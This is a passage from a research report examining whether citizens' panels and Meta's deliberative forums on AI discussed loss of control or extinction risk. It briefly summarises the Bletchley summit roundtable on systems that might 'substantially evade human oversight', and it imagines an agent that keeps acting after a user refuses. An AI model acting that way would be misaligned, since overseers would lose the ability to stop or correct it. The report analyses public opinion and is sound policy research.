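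That difference mattered when researchers used the council to describe public opinion on AI. Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) included it in *What do the public think about AI?*, a review for policymakers shortly before the government's AI Safety Summit. They acknowledged that the studies they reviewed hadn't necessarily asked about "safety", but thought the results could show where policymakers' attention differed from the public's main concerns. The council can support part of that argument, because its members had many hours to consider biometrics and kept returning to surveillance, discrimination and consent. But nobody asked them to compare these risks with extinction, so the council can't show whether they thought these risks were more important.

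## The People's Panel on AI, November 2023

The People's Panel on AI met in London in November 2023, the same week as an international summit, to judge what politicians, companies and researchers were saying about AI. The UK government had put machines escaping human control on the summit's agenda, a subject the Citizens' Biometrics Council had little reason to discuss in 2020. The panel's 11 members talked mainly about jobs, education, social media and how little influence the public had. They also watched a recording of a summit session that covered loss of control, and the next day said they had wanted to hear more about AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction". The organisers later wrote of fears about "robots taking over", but their bulletins don't quote any panel member describing human extinction or AI that people can't stop.

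### The summit and the Fringe

The government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the heads of leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. They discussed frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

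*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the summit, says the event would concentrate on two risks: misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and its own domestic policies, though it said it didn't mean to minimise them.

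Members of the public could send questions to the organisers on social media and watch the main speeches online. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, Davies (2023) objected that the official consultation before the summit had involved little or no direct discussion with the public. Connected by Data, where Tim Davies was research and practice director, set up the panel to fill this gap.

The AI Fringe was a separate programme of public talks, run by the consultancy Milltown Partners from 30 October to 3 November, mostly at the British Library. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists its daily themes, which included "AI for everyone", defining AI safety in practice, and work, law and democracy. According to Connected by Data's (2024) account of a discussion about the panel, the Fringe began with the aim of covering AI's present effects on society "rather than purely existential harms".

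The panel therefore had two very different events to review. On their web page, the organisers asked what priorities members had for the future governance of AI. This question was broad enough to include loss of control, but it steered members towards rules and institutions.

### Who took part, and for how long

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for citizens' assemblies by lottery, contacted people who had signed up to hear about such projects. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that more than 490 were interested. The Foundation drew 12 of them at random within quotas. The 12 panel members were aged 22 to 70, came from towns and rural areas across England, and included carers, civil servants and retired engineers. They ranged from people who could confidently explain AI to people who had never thought about it.

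All 12 panel members joined an introductory video call on 25 October. The organisers name only 11 people who took part in London, and the bulletins contain no explanation for the absence. This is probably why totals differ between descriptions of the project.

The main funder was the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. Further money came from a research programme called Accelerate and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. Staff from the Institute, the Kavli Centre and Milltown Partners sat on the advisory group. Milltown Partners ran the Fringe, so it was advising a panel that would review its own event.

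The organisers usually describe the panel as lasting four days in London, although the first was a half-day. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), issued on the third day, says members had needed only "six or so hours" of discussion to offer informed views. The four days presumably include everything members did, such as attending talks and trying out software, while the six hours cover only their own discussions up to that point. That figure excludes Friday morning's work on the recommendations and may also exclude the two-hour video call.

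The organisers had only six weeks to design, recruit and run the panel. Henrietta Hopkins, whose company Hopkins Van Mil facilitated the discussions, feared that this wouldn't do justice to deliberation, but said afterwards that the team had kept to its principles. A panel member called Janet found the week exhausting and said that people were waking at 3am to write down questions.

The independent evaluator also commented on the pace. In a remark Connected by Data published on the Thursday, the evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and praised the flexibility of the team and the panel. The evaluator didn't say in that remark whether the speakers represented a fair balance of opinion.

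### Four days in London

| Date | What the panel did | Named speakers and experts | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October | Video call about members' experience of AI and their concerns | None | No sign of either |
| 31 October | Discussed everyday AI; attended Fringe sessions | Nick Clegg, Madhumita Murgia, Nigel Shadbolt, Chloe Smith, Abeba Birhane | Clegg probably dismissed extreme fears in general terms |
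| 1 November | Tried generative AI; met scientists; attended Fringe sessions | Jack Stilgoe | No sign of either |
| 2 November | Watched the summit recording; questioned experts; attended Fringe sessions on work and democracy | Katie Arthur, Martin Tisné, Stilgoe, Abigail Gilbert; five speakers on democracy | Both, almost certainly, in the summit recording |
| 3 November | Reviewed the week, agreed recommendations and presented them | None | Members mentioned a "weapon of mass destruction" |

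#### Tuesday: "moral panic" and empty circuits

The panel began with AI that members already knew, such as smart speakers, food delivery apps and facial recognition. Members then went to the British Library to hear Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, and Murgia, a *Financial Times* journalist.

Clegg argued at an event in London that people were exaggerating the dangers of AI, citing earlier moral panics over video games, radio and the bicycle (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). He also described a "Dutch auction" in which critics competed to offer the most outlandish theory of how AI could go wrong. Hogg doesn't name the event, but Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) reports that Clegg was at the Fringe that Tuesday, so the panel probably heard these remarks. If so, members heard a case against extreme fears two days before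 they watched anyone explain them. Hogg doesn't quote Clegg naming extinction or loss of control.

Shadbolt, a computer scientist, and Smith, a Conservative MP, spoke next about why the country needed a conversation on AI safety. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) recorded Shadbolt's view that frontier models were not conscious and never would be, with "nothing at home in the circuits". A system doesn't need to be conscious to escape control, but Neff doesn't report whether Shadbolt discussed this.

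The day ended with an hour of reflection, with input from Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation. Members asked whether AI could learn common sense, and worried that unfair data would perpetuate inequality. Davies also notes that members learned about "model collapse", in which AI models get worse when they train on text that other models have written.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about threats to humanity's survival, held talks elsewhere on the same day. The bulletins don't list these talks among the events the panel attended.

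#### Wednesday: what ChatGPT didn't know

On Wednesday morning, members tried generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request. They asked ChatGPT who the prime minister was, and it named Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year earlier. One member said, "That really surprised me."

They then visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, where members of the public talk to scientists in timed conversations of about 15 minutes. The topics included health, work, creativity and truth, according to the Kavli Centre (KCESP). Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that a facilitator concluded that "understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful".

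The RSA's staff had formed a similar impression in 2018, when jurors tried some clumsy AI programs. Like that trial, the 2023 exercise revealed little about later systems, because chatbots that can search the web no longer have this weakness.

At a Fringe session on public involvement, panel members asked whether the speakers were approaching AI "the wrong way around" by starting with technology instead of what was good for society. That evening the panel members drew up questions they would rather start with, such as how people wanted to live, work and travel.

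#### Thursday: the summit recording

On Thursday the panel watched a recording of the summit's closing plenary from the day before, in which the chairs of eight private roundtables reported their conclusions. One of the roundtables was about loss of control.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the roundtable chairs' written conclusions. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Its participants considered the AI of the time fairly easy to control, because it needed prompting and was bad at planning. They said existing models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems able to "substantially evade human oversight and control". But they thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and suggested that governments might need to restrict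 or even pause some development.

The roundtable on misuse concluded that the latest models made it slightly easier for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the roundtable on science, which called for "non-removable off switches".

Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* confirms that the chairs gave their feedback by livestream, but the written conclusions aren't a transcript, so the recording may not include all of these points. Even so, a chair reporting on a roundtable about loss of control could hardly avoid the subject, so the panel almost certainly heard about it in the recording, and probably about existential risk too. The government had put both topics on the summit's agenda, and the panel's organisers chose to show the recording.

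The word "existential" may have caused confusion. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy researcher who chaired another roundtable, reported an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This is a threat to the survival of institutions and rights, which could be lost without anyone dying or losing control of a machine.

Afterwards, members talked to four experts about the roles of government, industry, universities and civil society. The experts were Arthur, from the government's technology department; Tisné, from the philanthropic organisation Luminate Strategic Initiatives; Stilgoe, from the research programme Responsible AI UK; and Gilbert, from the Institute for the Future of Work. *AI Fringe Day 4* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2023) also lists Gilbert in that morning's Fringe session on employment. The bulletin doesn't record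 whether anyone asked the four about loss of control.

In the last exercise of the day, members wrote postcards from 2028 describing a world in which AI was going well. They imagined personalised education, a more efficient health service, affordable housing and less time in front of screens. One postcard said the future was "not frightening" because people had learned about AI. The postcards mentioned no disasters, but the instructions had asked for good news, so it is not possible to tell from them whether members feared any.

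### What members said about danger and control

| Remark | When | Kind of statement | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fears" about "robots taking over" | Before the panel met | General takeover worry | Unclear; the organisers' description, with no member quoted |
| What happens when people rely on AI every day? | 25 October | General takeover worry, about dependence | Members, when organisers asked about their concerns |
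| Can AI "get into the wrong hands"? | 25 October | None of the four | Members, when organisers asked about their concerns |
| AI shouldn't replace people in critical roles, such as judges and jurors | During the week | Oversight of one system | Members, while discussing red lines |
| Citizens need to be able to say "that's gone too far" | During the week | None of the four | Unclear |
| AI is a possible weapon of mass destruction | 3 November | None of the four, but closest to extinction risk | Members, the day after the summit recording |

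The first call is the best evidence of what members already had in mind, because they hadn't yet heard any speakers. They mentioned healthcare, social media, manipulated information, jobs, reliance on AI and its safety. Asked to sum up their feelings in a word, they chose "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". Davies doesn't record what they were frightened of. The published list of concerns doesn't include extinction, despite the past year of headlines about it.

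Connected by Data used the phrase about robots in March 2024, while arguing that the public can quickly come to understand AI even if some people start with no knowledge "or just uninformed 'fears'". In context, the phrase seems to describe members of the panel, but it could refer to the public more generally. In a Joseph Rowntree Foundation essay, two of the organisers also say that fear was members' main emotion at the start, which they blame on talk of AI as new, complex and at the frontier.

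#### The weapon of mass destruction

On Friday morning members said they were glad that the declaration governments had signed at Bletchley recognised the importance of safety, and that they liked the comparisons they had heard that week with nuclear power and airlines. They had wanted to hear more about climate change, technologists' power, social media and citizens' involvement. They also asked for practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

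The remark is most naturally read as a worry about misuse, because a weapon normally has someone using it. It matches the question about "the wrong hands" that members had asked before the week began, and the summit's warnings about biological and chemical weapons. Such a weapon could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity's survival. Members may instead have meant AI that acts by itself, which would be closer to loss of control, but the organisers printed only the short phrase.

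Whatever they meant, members were asking for more attention to a catastrophic risk at the end of a week spent largely on everyday AI. They raised it alongside the current harms of social media and didn't treat the two as competing concerns.

The organisers' later summaries left out the request. In February 2024, the AI Fringe published a report with a chapter on the panel, which Connected by Data edited. The chapter covers trust, education, social media, work and regulation, but doesn't mention weapons. Davies's short summary of the facilitators' findings, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, doesn't mention them either. It lists members' red lines: AI shouldn't increase inequality, enable discriminatory profiling, abuse personal data or replace human contact where that contact is best for society.

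#### Hopes at the end of the week

A facilitator reported that some members left with fewer fears and more confidence to challenge AI that wasn't working in their interests. One member was "still on the fence" on Wednesday and had different hopes and concerns from before. Another had decided to learn about AI "instead of ignoring it and hoping it will go away".

In *Speech at AI UK Conference by member of People's Panel on AI*, Margaret (2024) read out some thoughts written a few days after the panel. They describe AI as a "bewildering world" full of "wondrous mysteries", which suggests the writer had not come to see it as an ordinary tool.

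The bulletins don't record how many people changed their minds, or what they changed their minds about. They support the organisers' claim that learning about AI made some members more hopeful, but they don't show that members considered extreme risks and rejected them.

### The seven recommendations

The panel presented its recommendations on Friday afternoon to an audience from industry, government, universities and civil society. It asked for:

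1. a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global south;
2. a British system of governance that puts citizens at the centre of decisions, with specialists providing evidence;
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI across society, including risks such as social media addiction;
4. a safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to fund;
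5. a continuing national conversation about AI, with the People's Panel kept in place;
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs;
7. transparency from everyone involved, for instance through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that others can examine when things go wrong.

None of these recommendations mentions loss of control or extinction. Recommendations 3 and 4 concern present or expected harms to users and workers. Recommendations 2, 5 and 6 are about who makes decisions, and would apply as much to a school's choice of software as to a dangerous model.

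The global body is the proposal that could most plausibly be read as a response to loss of control. An international authority would be useful because a country that restricts dangerous AI gains little protection if a company can build the same system elsewhere. But it would be equally useful for regulating social media companies that operate across borders. The panel described who should belong to the body but didn't propose powers to inspect, limit or shut down advanced systems.

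The flight recorder could also help by showing investigators how a system had begun to behave in ways its owners didn't intend. In aviation, though, investigators examine the recorder after a crash to make other aircraft safer. That approach works for a failed hiring tool or a contained accident with a powerful model, but it offers little protection against an accident that nobody can contain.

The summit's roundtables had proposed measures aimed more directly at loss of control: a pause in some development, tests in secure conditions and off switches that nobody can remove. Members may have heard all of these on Thursday, but the panel adopted none of them. Its seven recommendations fit present harms at least as well as loss of control, so they aren't evidence that members were worried about losing control of AI. Members had only one morning to agree on a few general priorities, so the recommendations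 don't show that they dismissed the risk either.

Members wanted enforceable rules. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one asked. They looked to the European Union's plans for AI and questioned why Britain wasn't developing stronger laws.

In December 2023 two panel members presented the recommendations at a conference held by the trade association techUK. The panel kept meeting online every month, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), which called on the organisers of future summits to include a similar public review.

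### Did the organisers tilt the agenda?

Connected by Data had taken a public position on the summit before the panel reached London. On 30 October more than 100 organisations sent the prime minister an open letter. Connected by Data had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). The letter called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI (quoted by UNI Global Union) and said that many people were already suffering harm.

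In Connected by Data's *What I've been doing* (2023), a staff member criticised the AI Safety Summit, held the same week as the panel, for "focussing entirely" on whether AI would kill everyone. This was an exaggeration, because the summit also had a roundtable on harm to society. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records participants' view that current harms needed the same urgency as risks at the frontier.

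The organisers began with everyday AI because they believed that people could judge smart speakers and job application software from experience, and that this would help them work out what rules they wanted for newer systems. They also thought that presenting AI as a mysterious frontier technology gave its makers too much authority, since only the makers would seem qualified to discuss it. The panel included complete beginners, who needed a starting point, and the summit was already drawing global attention to loss of control.

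Their approach still left that subject at a disadvantage. The bulletins name no one who explained to the panel in person how AI might escape control and why some researchers take the possibility seriously. Members apparently learned about it from a recording, which they couldn't question, but they met specialists in work and public participation face to face, some more than once. Clegg had probably ridiculed extreme predictions on the first afternoon. The organisers didn't control the Fringe's programme, but they chose which sessions to attend and whom to invite for the panel's own discussions.

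The organisers also don't seem to have been trying to suppress the topic. They showed the summit recording, published the remark about a weapon of mass destruction and ended the same bulletin by asking how the public could help future summits take safety seriously, "both in the here-and-now, and for the long-term". Members didn't list extinction among their concerns before the week began, so the speakers can't be the only reason the recommendations left it out.

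The industry chapter of the Fringe's report argued that existential risks, though important, "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". The panel's request on Friday morning suggests that its members disagreed, at least about weapons. To find out what they thought about loss of control, the organisers would have needed to let them question someone about it and give them time to discuss the answers.

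## Meta's Community Forums since 2022

Meta commissioned online discussions about how AI chatbots should behave, which 1,545 people in four countries joined on the last weekend of October 2023. They rated 38 proposals on subjects such as privacy, offensive jokes and romance. A year later, 887 people in five other countries rated 19 proposals about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. As Stanford University's researchers describe them, neither set included a proposal about human extinction or AI that people can't stop. The organisers don't report any participant raising these subjects either, but they quote very little of what people said.

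### Which forum is which

Sources number the forums differently, mainly because some leave out a small pilot on climate misinformation. Meta lists the forums by year and subject, and a later version of the list adds one on wearable devices.

| Date | Subject | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (pilot) | 257 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US |
| 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | Over 6,300 | 32 countries |
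| October 2023 | AI chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US |
| October 2024 | AI agents | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with other companies | 503 | India, US |
| November 2025 | Wearable devices | 550 | India, US |

The organisations that worked on Meta's forums number them differently. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, first worked with Meta on the metaverse forum, so it calls the 2023 forum the second and the 2024 forum the third. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that also worked on the climate pilot, calls the 2023 forum the third. The Stanford lab's press release *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* is about the 2024 forum, which was the second on generative AI.

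The metaverse is a set of virtual worlds where people meet through digital characters. Meta says its forum on the metaverse helped persuade it to add "mute assist", a tool that detects speech automatically. Participants discussed how people treat one another, so the forums' evidence about AI starts in 2023.

### How the 2023 forum worked

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels. About a third were interested in joining a series of online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group. 336 Brazilians, 402 Germans, 414 Spaniards and 393 Americans took part. Participants from each country deliberated separately, in their country's language.

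Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say the results apply to each country's whole population. Both claims are probably too strong. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed took part, and about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. YouGov adjusted the results for age, gender and education, but this can't fully correct for any unusual curiosity about AI among participants.

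The Behavioural Insights Team wrote the educational materials, and an advisory committee checked them and provided many of the experts. Democracy Technologies, an online publication that sent an observer, describes a 50-page information pack that explained how chatbots work and introduced the topics. Each proposal came with background information and arguments for and against it, and participants could also watch the material as videos.

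The forum held one session of about three hours on each of two days. Participants talked in video calls of roughly ten people, with 45 seconds for each contribution. Software, rather than a human facilitator, announced the topics, managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who hadn't spoken and moved each group on to the next proposal. Some participants didn't realise they could finish early, so there was a good deal of silence in the discussion the observer attended.

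Near the end of each session, the groups prepared questions for a panel of six experts. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in Stanford's online deliberations, explains that participants draft, edit and rank these questions themselves. Preparing the questions was their best chance to raise a subject the organisers had left out.

The control group answered the same surveys as the participants, before and after the event, but received no briefing material and joined no discussions. This let researchers separate the forum's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. If support for a proposal rose by ten percentage points among participants and by three in the control group, the forum would account for about seven. The comparison was especially useful in 2023, because news from the AI Safety Summit could have influenced anyone who answered the second survey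 late.

About 74% of the control group completed the second survey, but only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part. This weakens the comparison, because people who spent a weekend deliberating may have differed from those who only answered surveys. Chang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the two groups' demographics and their opinions before the event.

### What participants rated

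Chang and colleagues arrange the results under 12 questions. The table gives one proposal for each question, chosen because opinion on it moved noticeably in at least one country. The figures are the percentages of participants in favour before and after the forum, not adjusted for the control group.

| Subject | Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Chatbots should say they are bots in every response | 28→27 | 20→12 | 22→6 | 34→19 |
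| Sources | Chatbots should use sources from the user's national organisations | 67→69 | 42→51 | 54→61 | 48→59 |
| Perspectives | Chatbots should draw on national organisations' views, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 53→61 | 58→70 | 60→68 | 51→62 |
| Past conversations | Chatbots should use them even if the user isn't informed | 42→30 | 34→25 | 45→38 | 44→34 |
| Online activity | Chatbots should prioritise standard answers that don't rely on user data | 51→61 | 49→57 | 53→57 | 59→65 |
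| Predictability | Users should control how unpredictable a chatbot is | 68→69 | 59→70 | 66→72 | 67→75 |
| Offence | Entertaining characters should be able to say things some people find offensive | 52→46 | 38→45 | 43→49 | 45→53 |
| Intended use | Entertaining characters shouldn't answer questions outside their role | 42→48 | 41→49 | 41→56 | 43→58 |
| Human likeness | Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53→63 | 53→58 | 46→62 | 47→52 |
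| Emotions | Chatbots should use emotional cues to offer support, only if the user is informed | 64→68 | 67→76 | 58→69 | 55→61 |
| Romance with chatbots | Informed users should be able to use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 38→38 | 26→37 | 30→37 | 37→37 |
| Help with human relationships | Users should be able to get a chatbot's help without the other person knowing | 35→29 | 21→18 | 16→19 | 26→26 |

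The largest shifts were about 16 percentage points. In Spain, the share who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54% on a general question that didn't mention informing users. In the United States, opposition to using past conversations without informing the user rose from 36% to 52%.

Participants often accepted a feature if the user knew about it. After the forum, 64% to 79% of participants, depending on the country, opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users, but majorities in every country accepted it if users were informed. Support for using past conversations was highest, at 78% to 88%, when users could also see and delete their chat history.

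Part of the rise in support came from people who had been undecided. The share of Americans who wanted entertainment chatbots to stay within their role rose by nearly 16 points, while "don't know" answers fell by nearly 11 and opposition by less than three. The discussions seem to have led more of them to form an opinion than to reverse one.

Meta's own summary, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, makes the changes in participants' views sound larger than they were. In it, Broxmeyer writes that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That figure matches the rise, from 39.5% to 60%, in the share of Germans who correctly explained what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or produce false information. This was a gain in knowledge, and none of the shifts in support for the proposals was as large.

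### Searching for loss of control

None of the 2023 proposals concerns machines taking over, AI that resists being shut down or human extinction. In the proposals on predictability, the organisers contrasted "unpredictable and edgy" answers with safe, consistent ones. About three-quarters of participants in each country wanted chatbots that provide information to be predictable. Unpredictable behaviour is also one reason people worry about advanced AI, but users could presumably make these chatbots' answers more predictable by changing a setting.

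The survey also asked whether participants agreed with eight general statements about chatbots. Four were about bias, privacy, fake news and wrong answers, and three were about the benefits of efficiency, creativity and relief from loneliness. The eighth was that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically, which resembles a worry about becoming too dependent on AI. Agreement with this statement fell from 60% to 53% in Brazil and from 69% to 65% in Spain, but hardly changed in Germany or the United States. The organisers wrote the statement, so these figures don't measure how many people would have mentioned dependence unprompted.

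The share of participants who thought AI's overall impact was positive rose in every country: from 78% to 82% in Brazil, 56% to 61% in Germany, 66% to 75% in Spain and 50% to 54% in the United States. This increase doesn't measure how participants felt about losing control, because someone who finds chatbots useful today may still fear what more powerful systems could do.

The published descriptions of the briefing material mention how chatbots work and the arguments about each proposal, but no catastrophic risks. The knowledge test also indicates what the material covered, because the material contained all the answers. Its five questions were about ways to use chatbots, the challenges of using them, how they work, hallucinations and training data. The 50-page pack could still have briefly mentioned more extreme dangers.

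The groups' questions to the experts would be more revealing. There were 166 small groups, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's press release, *Navigating the Future of AI*. Each could write questions about anything that worried its members, but Chang and colleagues' report has no section on what they asked. Its introduction refers to a "qualitative section" on why people changed their minds, but the table of contents doesn't list one.

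#### What people said in the groups

The Behavioural Insights Team analysed a sample of the discussions and published a short account of its findings. Participants debated whether chatbots should prioritise local or international sources, and how far ideas about human rights vary between cultures. Many wanted chatbots to cite their sources. People in Germany and Spain thought AI needed a universal ethical code to be safe, though the team didn't report what dangers those participants had in mind. The account includes no remark about AI taking over, but the team calls it a "snapshot" and quotes participants only twice.

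The observer from Democracy Technologies heard a group discuss whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots. The first speaker had no objection if users were informed, and cited the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another participant found the idea creepy but thought it might be less harmful than prostitution.

The participant's mention of *Her* in Meta's forum doesn't count as discussing loss of control, even though the film ends with the AI assistants leaving their users, who can do nothing about it. The proposal on the screen was about romance, and the participant apparently mentioned the film only as an example of that. By contrast, the juror who asked the RSA's experts about *Terminator* had been wondering how far the technology could go.

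A more thorough search could look for words such as "extinction", "shut down" or "take over" in the platform's transcripts of the discussions. For *Beyond Polarization*, researchers had transcripts of the 2023 forum but didn't use them to study why opinions changed, because they couldn't match the conversations clearly to the survey questions. That problem wouldn't prevent a word search. Stanford says Meta is supporting independent researchers who will study data from the forums.

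Until someone does this, the lack of such remarks is weak evidence. The published accounts of Meta's forum are mostly organized around the proposals, unlike Ipsos MORI's account of the Royal Society's dialogue. Participants in several of the 166 groups could have talked about extinction without changing any figure in Stanford's results.

### A ballot that participants couldn't change

According to published descriptions of the forum, participants could express their views by rating the proposals, speaking in their groups and preparing questions for the experts. None of these descriptions mentions a way for participants to add or reword a proposal. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies this as a general limit of deliberative polls, which rely on a "pre-defined restricted set of options".

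The method requires a fixed list of proposals because researchers can measure a change of opinion only if people answer the same question before and after the discussions. A proposal that a group came up with during the discussions would have no earlier result for comparison. Comparing countries would also be difficult if each had its own proposals.

The fixed list makes a deliberative poll much less likely than a jury to record an unexpected worry. Suppose a participant in Madrid believed that companies should stop developing AI until they could be sure of controlling it. They could say so for 45 seconds and try to persuade the group to ask the experts about it. If the other members preferred a question about privacy, the group would not put the concern to the experts. The participant would then rate proposals about humanlike chatbots and chat histories, and their objection would not appear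 in the published percentages.

Members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council wrote their own recommendations, and the ICO's jurors produced reports in their own words. Meta's forums had far more participants but gave them no opportunity to do either.

The omissions can also carry over into later research. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used the American results as a standard for judging how AI chatbots influence people's opinions. They recruited 4,088 Americans, asked most of them to discuss policy proposals with an AI model, and compared the changes in their views with the changes in four of Stanford's deliberative polls. They sorted the 34 proposals from Meta's forum into six topics, including sources, humanlike chatbots and personalisation. On these proposals, conversations with AI tended to move opinion in the same direction as the forum had. The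 study can't show how chatbots influence opinions about loss of control, because its questions came from polls that didn't cover it.

### AI agents, 2024 and 2025

By October 2024, companies were developing AI agents as well as chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) defines an agent as AI that responds to prompts by "performing actions for you, or on your behalf". For example, an agent could book a table at a restaurant that a chatbot might only suggest. Agents are more relevant to loss of control because a system that can act may do harm before anyone reads its output.

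Meta and the Stanford lab held the 2024 forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants. Another 1,033 people formed the control group. The guiding questions were how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact.

*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, contains the fullest summary of the 19 proposals. Participants preferred agents that let users choose what the agents remembered about them, told users which tasks the agents had completed and asked clarifying questions before producing anything. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks by themselves if users couldn't see what was happening. They also wanted people to learn about AI before using it.

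Participants did not seem alarmed by AI agents that act without being asked. Hernandez Marquez's *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* reports that, before the discussions, Turkish participants generally supported agents that completed tasks autonomously to save time. Across the forum, support for the statement that more proactive agents are intrusive fell after deliberation. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

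In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran what it called the first Industry-Wide Forum, with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, were comfortable with AI agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were more open to risky uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action.

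#### Control of a product, or control of AI?

| View put to participants | Forum | Kind of statement | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents should be transparent about the tasks they complete | 2024 | Oversight of one system | The organisers, in a proposal |
| Agents should complete tasks autonomously to save time | 2024 | None of the four | The organisers, in a proposal |
| Agents should ask clarifying questions before producing anything | 2024 | None of the four | The organisers, in a proposal |
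| More proactive agents are intrusive | 2024 | None of the four | The organisers, in a survey statement |
| Agents should get approval before completing an action | 2025 | Oversight of one system | Probably the organisers, who asked about safeguards and user controls |

All these items concern a user's control of a product. If someone asks an agent to book a cheap flight and it chooses the wrong airport, an approval step lets the person cancel before paying. This step assumes that the agent will wait for an answer and obey it. Loss of control would mean the agent kept buying tickets after the user refused, and the company running it couldn't shut it down.

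The answers are still somewhat relevant to loss of control. An agent that must ask before every important action has fewer opportunities to undermine human control, and Bengio and colleagues list opportunity as one of the conditions for loss of control. Approval would also help prevent passive loss of control, but only if users read what they were approving. A person asked to approve the hundredth booking of the year might defer to the agent, as one of the ICO's jurors expected doctors to do with an accurate machine.

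As far as the published summaries show, participants weren't asked to consider whether humanity could lose control of AI. Someone who supports an approval step because of the risk to a bank account hasn't given an opinion on that question.

### Has the agenda become wider?

The Industry-Wide Forum had a slightly broader subject than Meta's earlier forums. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The first question could include whether some tasks are too dangerous to delegate, and participants did discuss high-stakes uses. In the published findings, though, the people at risk are patients and bank customers.

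More outsiders were also involved. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, and academics from two Indian institutions helped to check the briefing material, and some of these reviewers also served as experts. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, was another reviewer. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, it described the issues more broadly, asking what "leeway and limits" agents should have and how people should weigh oversight against convenience and speed. Those questions are closer to the subject of loss of control, although they still assume that people will be able to enforce the limits they choose.

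The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab knew that specialists disagreed about more serious dangers. Its invitation to a 2025 symposium on AI agents says that some people see "immediate and serious threats to society" while others think such worries are exaggerated or premature. The published findings from the November 2025 forum don't report what the public thought about this disagreement.

The lab has also run a deliberative poll on legislation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in a Colorado AI law in October 2025. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, much like the systems that the RSA's jury considered in 2018. Participants discussed what governments should require of companies, which Meta's forums hadn't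 emphasised, but the focus on this law moved the discussion further from advanced AI. Meta's forum on wearable devices the following month was about privacy and who should set the rules.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said another Industry-Wide Forum would take place in 2026, with more companies and a broader discussion of agents. The announcement doesn't specify the new topics.

### Why Meta asks, and who chooses the questions

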